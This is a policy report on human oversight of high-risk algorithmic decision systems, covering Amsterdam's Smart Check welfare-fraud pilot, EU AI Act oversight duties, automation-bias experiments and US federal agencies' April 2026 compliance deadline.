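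This nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It did not help men, and it made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that bias could also persist against people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background. A test that compares all women with all men, and then all migrants with everyone else, can easily miss that bias.

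The city was satisfied nonetheless. Its internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, and it stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran between April and August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. City council members learned of it only in March, the month officials had planned to start it.

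According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mainly led the city to investigate more people, while the share of investigations that found a real problem barely changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The direction of the bias had reversed since the first test and now resembled that of the caseworkers' bias. The journalists also found that applicants with children were wrongly flagged at a higher rate, a disparity the city had not checked for.

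One fairly clear cause of the extra investigations is that more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice. The city sent every application with a score above 0.56 for investigation. If half of applicants needed investigation, an accurate score of 0.56 would mean a 56% chance that an applicant did. If only 7% need it, and real applicants differ from the training cases in nothing else, the odds fall to about 0.1 to 1 (0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93). An applicant just above the limit would then have roughly a 9% chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse considers this fault easy to fix by raising the limit.

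The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it may partly be chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would then mean 98 women and 80 men wrongly flagged. With numbers this small, a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. A pilot of a few months was probably too short to show whether the model was biased, unless the bias was very large.

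The city's own evaluation is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's findings, because more investigations with about the same success rate would mean more wrongful ones.

Lighthouse's account is more credible on this point because it published the counts behind its analysis, while the city's summary contains no figures. But the city ran those tests itself to protect applicants' privacy, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

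A silent trial might have resolved the disagreement. Caseworkers would have kept screening applications without seeing the model's scores, and the city could have compared their choices with the model's for the same people. The Pulitzer Center story says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The register entry fits Lighthouse's version better because it describes staff checking labels the model had already assigned.

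### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, though De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) responsible for social affairs, decided later that month to stop the pilot and told the council. He later explained that he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias. Council members held a technical session on the evaluation in March 2024 and agreed with him in April.

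According to the dates in the register, the pilot had already ended in September, so the city was in effect refusing to extend it. This was easier than shutting down a running system, because caseworkers had been doing the job until a few months before. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but existing staff did much of the work and the true total is uncertain.

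The city's formal reason for withdrawing the model was that it could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No selection method could meet that condition, and the caseworkers had already failed to meet it. A more useful threshold for stopping would have been a maximum acceptable gap between groups, together with the number of applications needed to measure it. The city could then have applied the same limit to its staff.

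### Comparing a model with its alternatives

NIST asks for a comparison of this kind in MAP 3 and MANAGE 2.1 but gives no method. A simple one is to add up three costs for each option:

Total cost = running cost + (missed cases × cost of each) + (wrongful investigations × cost of each)

The last term is difficult to estimate. A wrongful investigation takes up the applicant's time, delays payments and causes distress, and it may discourage other people from applying for help they are entitled to. These harms have no market price, so the best approach is to try several values and see whether the decision changes.

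A hypothetical city has 1,000 applications, 50 of which contain a serious error. It can have caseworkers choose 70 to investigate, as they do now, or it can draw 20 at random. It can also use a model together with caseworkers. As in Amsterdam's pilot, this leads to more investigations (100) with nearly the same success rate as caseworkers alone.

| | Caseworkers alone | Random selection | Model with caseworkers |
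|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors found | 30 | 1 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 49 | 10 |
| Wrongful investigations | 40 | 19 | 60 |
| Running cost | €31,000 | €6,000 | €38,000 |

The running cost includes €300 per investigation. On top of that, the caseworkers' screening costs €10,000, and the model with its checks costs €8,000. Each missed error costs €3,000, counting both the money the city never recovers and the trouble that debt causes the recipient. The totals then depend on the weight given to a wrongful investigation:

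| Cost of one wrongful investigation | Caseworkers alone | Random selection | Model with caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | €111,000 | €162,500 | **€98,000** |
| €2,000 | **€171,000** | €191,000 | €188,000 |
| €4,000 | €251,000 | **€229,000** | €308,000 |

The model is cheapest up to a weight of €1,150, caseworkers alone are cheapest from there to about €2,950, and random selection is cheapest above that. A council can ask whether finding ten more errors is worth 20 more wrongful investigations and €7,000 in running costs, without having to agree on an exact weight. Benefit recipients can help answer that question.

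Random selection has the best result in the last row only because it leads to so few investigations. Caseworkers limited to 20 investigations would almost certainly find more than one error, and so would wrongly investigate fewer than 19 people. Given a result like this, the city should consider investigating fewer people, whichever method it uses.

If Smart Check had worked as the city hoped, the weight would have mattered much less. Suppose the model led to 70 investigations, of which 35 found errors, at a running cost of €29,000. It would then miss fewer errors than caseworkers alone and lead to fewer people being wrongly investigated, so it would be better at any weight.

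The table also leaves out the €535,000 cost of building the model. At a weight of €500, the model saves €13,000 per 1,000 applications. With 5,000 applications a year, roughly the pace of Amsterdam's pilot, it would take about eight years to recover that cost. The totals also do not show who bears the harm. The same 60 wrongful investigations could be spread evenly over the city or fall almost entirely on single mothers, so the city should set a separate limit on the gap between groups.

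In practice, the numbers of errors and wrongful investigations have to be measured. For the combined option, this means testing the model and the staff together, because workers may ignore the scores or rely on them too much. *Better Together?* (2025) describes such a test in child protection, which randomized whether workers could see an algorithm's score. Workers wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

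Missed errors, like missed sepsis cases, are found only if someone checks a random sample of the cases that passed. Random selection is therefore useful even to a city that would never rely on it alone. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) discusses random selection in part of a chapter of its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024).

The sample would have to be large, however. In the invented city, checking 300 approved applications would find about six errors under the caseworkers and three under the model, too few to tell the methods apart reliably. Because nearly all of the 300 people would have done nothing wrong, a light check of documents would be easier to justify than a home visit.

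### Whether the project should have begun

On one reading, the safeguards worked. The city first tested the model on old applications, found a bias and corrected it, limited the pilot to a few months, and abandoned the model when the results were poor. It also let journalists examine the failure. Smart Check affected few people compared with the childcare benefits scandal, which went on for six years.

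The other reading is that the city should have stopped in March 2022, when the Participation Council told it to. De Zwart argues that the city used every tool recommended for responsible AI and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He questions whether people should be judged by data on past behaviour at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, points to the alternatives the city gave up, such as hiring more people for personal contact with residents. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, says her group opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination.

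The results most strongly support the objection that the intrusion was disproportionate. The pilot showed little or no improvement in finding errors to justify the intrusion, and the city learned this partly by investigating real people. The prediction of discrimination has weaker support, because the evidence of bias in the pilot was uncertain and pointed to different groups from those in the first test.

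Opponents of the project also have to account for the city's return to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept, and the auditor Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet answers that her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. She objected to the city treating applicants with suspicion, which replacing the caseworker with a model would not have changed.

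The city might never have measured its caseworkers' bias without the project, but it has been slow to act on the finding and has postponed a promised report on human bias several times. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role.

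Bodaar now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. De Zwart has suggested using the technology instead to look for residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That would still mean processing personal data, but people picked out by mistake would get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

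## The EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

If Amsterdam built Smart Check today, it would have to plan for the European Union's AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. For certain AI systems, the Act legally requires several measures that NIST only recommends, including human oversight. The lawmakers assumed that a person with the right training and authority can notice when a system is wrong and will then act, but experiments give some reason to doubt this.

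### Which systems are high-risk

The Act has four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Practices at the top level, such as social scoring, are illegal. Most AI systems are at the bottom level, where there are few or no duties. The oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, the second-highest level.

*High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains the two reasons a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration.

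The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes the example of a system that flags benefit applications for investigation, after which a human case handler takes over. The Commission considers this system high-risk because a flag can delay or block a payment. Smart Check did almost exactly the same thing. A system that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency is also high-risk. The housing association's repair sorter probably isn't, since it doesn't decide who gets a home.

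An organisation can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having an employee approve each decision. According to a summary of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

The duties depend on an organisation's role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Amsterdam would have been both provider and deployer, while the housing association would only be a deployer.

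### Article 9: testing against limits set in advance

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks a system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system before release. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9* calls for tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

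The provider of a credit model might decide before testing that it must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the applicants the model rates as safe will default within a year. Suppose 2.5% of them default in the test. With 5,000 such applicants, the upper confidence limit is about 2.9% and the model passes. With 1,000, the limit is about 3.3% and the model fails. A probabilistic threshold therefore also determines how large the test must be.

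However, the provider chooses the metric and the threshold, and tests in real-world conditions are optional. The duty to test also falls on the provider, which knows less than its customers about where they will use the system. Epic's own tests did not predict how its sepsis model would perform at Michigan, and Article 26, on deployers, contains no general duty to test a system locally before switching it on. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative, which is a weaker requirement. These articles also don't require anyone to compare the system with a non-AI alternative, a comparison that NIST suggests.

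### Articles 14 and 26: who oversees, and with what powers

Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
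- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

What counts as a safe state depends on the task. For a credit model, it could mean that unfinished applications go to a queue for human review instead of being refused automatically. A surgical robot can't simply freeze with an instrument inside the patient, and stopping an AI agent may leave half-finished actions on other companies' computers.

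The rule is strictest for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The provider only has to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and nobody has to show that they resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why a stricter rule would be hard to enforce. To find that a machine had unduly influenced an overseer, a court would need to know what the unbiased decision was. In hiring, people disagree about what a fair decision is, and it is unclear whether the overseer has to accept the provider's definition. Amsterdam had the same problem when it chose a fairness measure for Smart Check. For now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove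 automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately.

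For the systems it covers, Article 26 goes well beyond MANAGE 2.4, because it makes suspension compulsory. The deployer doesn't have to wait for proof. Michigan's committee acted on a similar basis when it stopped the sepsis alerts after nurses complained. But Article 26 contains no numerical threshold, no duty to keep a fallback ready and no criteria for restarting. A deployer that neglects its duty to monitor may never find a reason to suspend. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

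### Article 60: tests on real people

Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems on real people before release. The original text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, covered only the uses listed in Annex III. Lawmakers extended the article in 2026 to many regulated products, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws.

The provider first submits a testing plan to the national authority. According to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a summary by the compliance company The Art of Service, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law requires an express authorisation. The provider also has to register the test. The test may run only as long as its purpose requires, and for at most six months. The provider can extend it once by another six months after explaining why to the authority.

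Participants must give informed consent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, they must first receive clear information about the test's nature, its aims and any inconvenience. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for the deletion of their data. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test.

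Amsterdam's pilot would have had trouble with two of these conditions, consent and reversibility. Applicants who are hiding income are unlikely to volunteer for a test of a fraud model, so the city would learn little about other applicants by testing only volunteers. The consent requirement has an exception for law enforcement, but a welfare office would not normally qualify. Reversal would also be difficult because deleting a flag doesn't undo an unannounced home visit.

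Article 60 covers only the period before a system goes on the market or into service. A hospital that pilots a finished product it has bought is an ordinary deployer, so it has the duties in Article 26 but no six-month limit on the pilot.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties in Articles 9, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them in an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex, signed on 8 July 2026, sets these dates:

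| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, so companies should not count on another delay. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 60, which is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026.

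Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for years. A provider that has put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can go on selling the same type and model under the old rules as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption gives a bank with an old credit model a reason not to redesign it, even if drift has made the model less accurate and a redesign would help customers.

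The Act gives little detail on what effective oversight looks like in practice. Harmonised standards are meant to supply it. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, and it amended the request in June 2025. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

The first harmonised standard became official only in autumn 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the quality management system that providers need under Article 17. It gives no presumption of compliance with Article 14, so providers still have to work out what effective oversight requires. The standards process has also been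 criticised for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in late November to make the standards bodies' work more transparent.

### An overseer for a bank's credit model

Suppose a bank receives 1,200 applications for consumer loans a week. It buys a model that recommends approving 900 and refusing 300, and loan officers make the decisions. The model is high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness for loans. By December 2027 the bank has to put someone in charge of overseeing it, and that person needs four things:

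- Information: the provider's instructions and the model's known limits, the main reasons behind each recommendation, and weekly figures on refusals, overrides, complaints and defaults, broken down by group.
- Time: at ten minutes each, reviewing all 300 recommended refusals and a random 45 of the approvals takes 57.5 hours a week, which is more than one full-time job. In 20 hours, the overseer would have about three and a half minutes per case.
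- Authority: the power to overturn a recommendation and to suspend the model without asking the manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans. Overrides should not count against the staff who make them.
- A stop procedure: a written threshold, a deputy for holidays, a human queue for unfinished applications, a list of whom to notify, and conditions for restarting.

The breakdown by group matters because discrimination is very hard to see in single cases. If half of the applicants are women and the model recommends refusing 28% of them but 22% of the men, the overseer sees about 34 refused women and 26 refused men on an average day, a difference that is easy to overlook. Over a week, the totals are 168 women and 132 men, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the applicants' incomes may differ, but the bank should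 investigate.

Checking for ethnic bias is harder because the bank needs data on ethnicity, which EU law protects. The Omnibus allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain kinds of bias, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

The fallback may be the most expensive part. If a full manual assessment takes 30 minutes, 1,200 applications a week would take 600 hours, the work of about 17 officers. If a bank has reassigned most of its loan officers, pressing the stop button will leave customers waiting weeks for an answer, so the overseer may hesitate to press it.

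Banks satisfy the monitoring duty in Article 26 if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law. This exemption mentions only monitoring, so banks probably still have to appoint a competent overseer and suspend a risky system. The German engineering association VDE notes that banks must also assess the effect on fundamental rights when they use AI to check creditworthiness.

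Responsibility is less clear when a credit agency runs the model and sells the bank a score. The Commission's examples treat the agency as the deployer. The person officially assigned to oversee the model may then work at the agency and never see an applicant's file, while the loan officer who reviews it can't stop the model.

### How good an overseer has to be

Even an attentive overseer can make the results worse. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* cites a paper by Langer, Baum and Schlicker that treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a person must pick out a few wrong outputs among many correct ones. Overseers can miss wrong outputs or overturn correct ones.

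Suppose 15 of the bank's 300 recommended refusals are wrong because those applicants would have repaid. A loan officer overturns 40% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. The officer then approves 6 good applicants but also grants about 14 loans that will go bad, so the number of mistakes rises from 15 to about 23.

In general, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong, and the overseer overturns a share *h* of the wrong outputs and *f* of the correct ones, oversight reduces the number of mistakes only when *h* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). With 5% of outputs wrong, the overseer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. This required ratio rises as the system becomes more accurate. Oversight can still be worthwhile if one type of mistake is much worse than the other. In this example, the officer does more good than harm if refusing a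 good applicant is at least 2.4 times as bad as granting a bad loan.

Overseers also get little feedback to learn from. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses a system that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 based on recorded video interviews, and lists the later job performance of the people hired as one outcome. The employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, just as the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

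### What experiments have found

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested human oversight in hiring and lending, two of the areas the Act covers. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made these decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, while others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

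The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, though their own prejudices still affected the results. A fair system therefore protected applicants better than human oversight did. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. The applicants were hypothetical, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work, but this can't easily explain why they accepted both systems' advice equally often.

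An American experiment found that biased advice can also create new bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates of different ethnic backgrounds for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

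Training may not be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations in three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect, but it does show that well-informed doctors remained vulnerable to the chatbot's errors. This is a problem for a law that relies on awareness.

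*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) had already found much the same in radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 80% to 20%. Experience gave some protection, which supports the demand for competence in Article 26, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

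Other results are more favourable to human oversight. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. However, the civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

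The most encouraging evidence comes from real work at a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they could check the score against their own information. By contrast, the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had only a few résumés and the AI's recommendation.

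Together, the studies suggest that overseers do best when they know something the system doesn't. A related analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

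The order of work also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Adding an explanation to the advice worked less well. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a provider that asks its customers what they prefer may remove the safeguard. MASAI's radiologists also looked at each scan before displaying the AI's marks.

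### Ben Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green thinks that rules like Article 14 can do harm. His article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the first on NIST's reading list on oversight, examines 41 such policies and finds two faults. The first is that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice.

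The second fault follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, a government can adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise reject as too unreliable or unfair. Officials can answer any concern by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the front-line worker, who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

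Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review this case and approve or reject it. Amsterdam's Participation Council would have fitted this role if the city had had to follow its advice.

Defenders of the duty accept much of the evidence but still think oversight can work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that it can if the overseer has enough power to change the outcome, enough insight into the system and the situation, enough self-control, and the right intentions. On this view, oversight failed in experiments partly because it was badly designed. The professionals in the JRC's study had no clear guidance on when to override the system, and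 some put their employer's interests first, so at least one of the four conditions was not met.

Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules should allow for the possibility that oversight fails. Overseers should give reasons, decide in groups, serve for limited periods, and answer to others who review their work. This proposal is somewhat closer to Green's position because it no longer relies on one attentive person.

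The Act also weakens the objection about blame. The duties in Article 26 fall on the deployer, so an authority would fine the bank and not its loan officer. If the officer had three minutes per case and no power to stop the model, the bank would have broken the law even if the officer had also been careless. This protection is incomplete, since the bank could still dismiss the officer and tell customers it had dealt with the problem.

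Green's objection that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable is harder to answer. A bank can appoint a qualified overseer, give a course on automation bias and install a stop button without finding out whether the overseer catches any errors. The experiments suggest many overseers would catch few, particularly when they have no independent information. Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies at least as well to banks, because they don't have to answer to voters.

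One objection to his proposal is that it could block useful systems. If the model must meet a high standard of proof and the staff need not meet any, the comparison will always favour the old method, even where the staff are also biased, as in Amsterdam. A fairer version would apply the same test to both.

Such a test need not be expensive. Over a few months, the bank could add 50 deliberately wrong recommendations to the loan officers' queue and correct any the officers missed before they reached a customer. If the officers caught 40 of them, the bank could be 95% confident that their true detection rate was between about 67% and 89%. The bank would also have to count how many correct recommendations the officers overturned. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and an authority could reasonably ask for figures like these as evidence. Whether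 any authority will do so may not be clear until after December 2027.

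## US federal agencies: the April 2026 deadline to comply or stop

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to their riskiest uses of AI or stop those uses. In July 2026, the EU postponed a similar deadline for its duties on high-risk AI.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, had set the deadline a year earlier in a memorandum usually called M-25-21. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping safeguards for the public. It binds agencies but creates no rights for the public, so enforcement depends mostly on OMB and the agencies themselves.

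### Which uses are high-impact

The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact when they rely on AI in this way. They include medical diagnosis, face recognition in policing, hiring, and benefit fraud detection, a category that would have covered Amsterdam's Smart Check.

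An official who believes a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

M-25-21 replaced a March 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration, which had separate labels for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses. Langevin (2026) compares the two memoranda in *Who Governs Government AI?* and finds that agencies must still test, assess and monitor their systems, but no longer have to notify the public in plain language or offer people a way to opt out. Because most of the safeguards carried over, agencies in effect had about two years to prepare.

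The rules do not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards. Most other agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* notes that the Department of Defense is exempt from this requirement and that the inventories leave out non-public uses.

### The seven minimum practices

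For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment and keep it up to date.
3. Monitor the system's performance and any harmful effects.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

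The tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". Agencies often buy systems without access to the code, model or data, but Vought doesn't accept this as a reason to skip testing. In that case, the agency can send its own queries to the system and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

Sending queries to the system is safer than giving the vendor the test data. If an agency has 1,000 old benefit claims and knows their correct outcomes, it can enter them and count the errors itself. If it hands the claims to the vendor, it has to trust the vendor's count, and the vendor might train the next version on them. OMB encourages agencies to check for this when they buy AI, but it does not require a field test with the officials who will use the output.

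The impact assessment must compare the system's expected benefits with the agency's existing process and summarise the costs and savings. The EU's rules do not require that comparison. The agency does not have to consider a third option, such as a simpler form. It can also support its claims with "qualitative analysis" alone, so it could go ahead without counting how many mistakes its staff make now.

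Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment. The reviewer can't block the project, but their comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs for it. The signature makes it harder to blame a front-line worker later. OMB also encourages agencies to give this decision to someone accountable for the results of the work. That person probably understands the task well, but may also be the one who asked for the system.

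The oversight rule requires a fail-safe to limit serious harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". OMB allows exceptions to human approval, for example for an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once. Agencies do not have to set a numerical stop threshold or keep a fallback ready.

If a high-impact system performs poorly, M-25-21 requires the agency to have a plan to discontinue it until the problem is fixed, and to stop using it if the risk can't be adequately reduced. The agency must also "safely discontinue" any use that does not comply with the minimum practices. The April deadline concerned compliance, so an agency could meet it with a poor system that had complete safeguards on paper, but not with a good system that lacked an independent review.

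### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. People must be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB doesn't limit how many people a pilot can involve or how many months it can last, whereas the EU normally limits real-world tests to six months. Amsterdam's pilot would plausibly have qualified, since the city could have argued that it was not possible to let applicants opt out of a fraud check.

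The exemption could matter a great deal because nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known stage were pilots or had not yet reached deployment, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings.

The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Langevin considers these grounds more permissive than the Biden administration's. But FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* quotes the same grounds from the earlier policy, so the change may be mainly in tone.

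Agencies have rarely used waivers. None of the roughly 20 compliance plans FedScoop found in autumn 2025 disclosed one. In April 2026, FedScoop gave only one example, the Department of Energy's waiver of the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver.

A likely reason for the small number of waivers is that it is easier to decide that a use is not high-impact. That decision removes all seven practices at once, while a waiver removes only the practices it names and must be renewed every year.

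### What agencies reported in April 2026

Agencies had a lot left to do at the start of 2026. They had reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had not completed the required steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*.

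After the deadline, FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* combines their answers with their updated inventories:

| Agency | High-impact uses | What the agency did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 90 deployed | Filled in all nine compliance fields for each; moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
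| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance; said it had paused or stopped anything that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Reported proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; gave no appeal process for either use |
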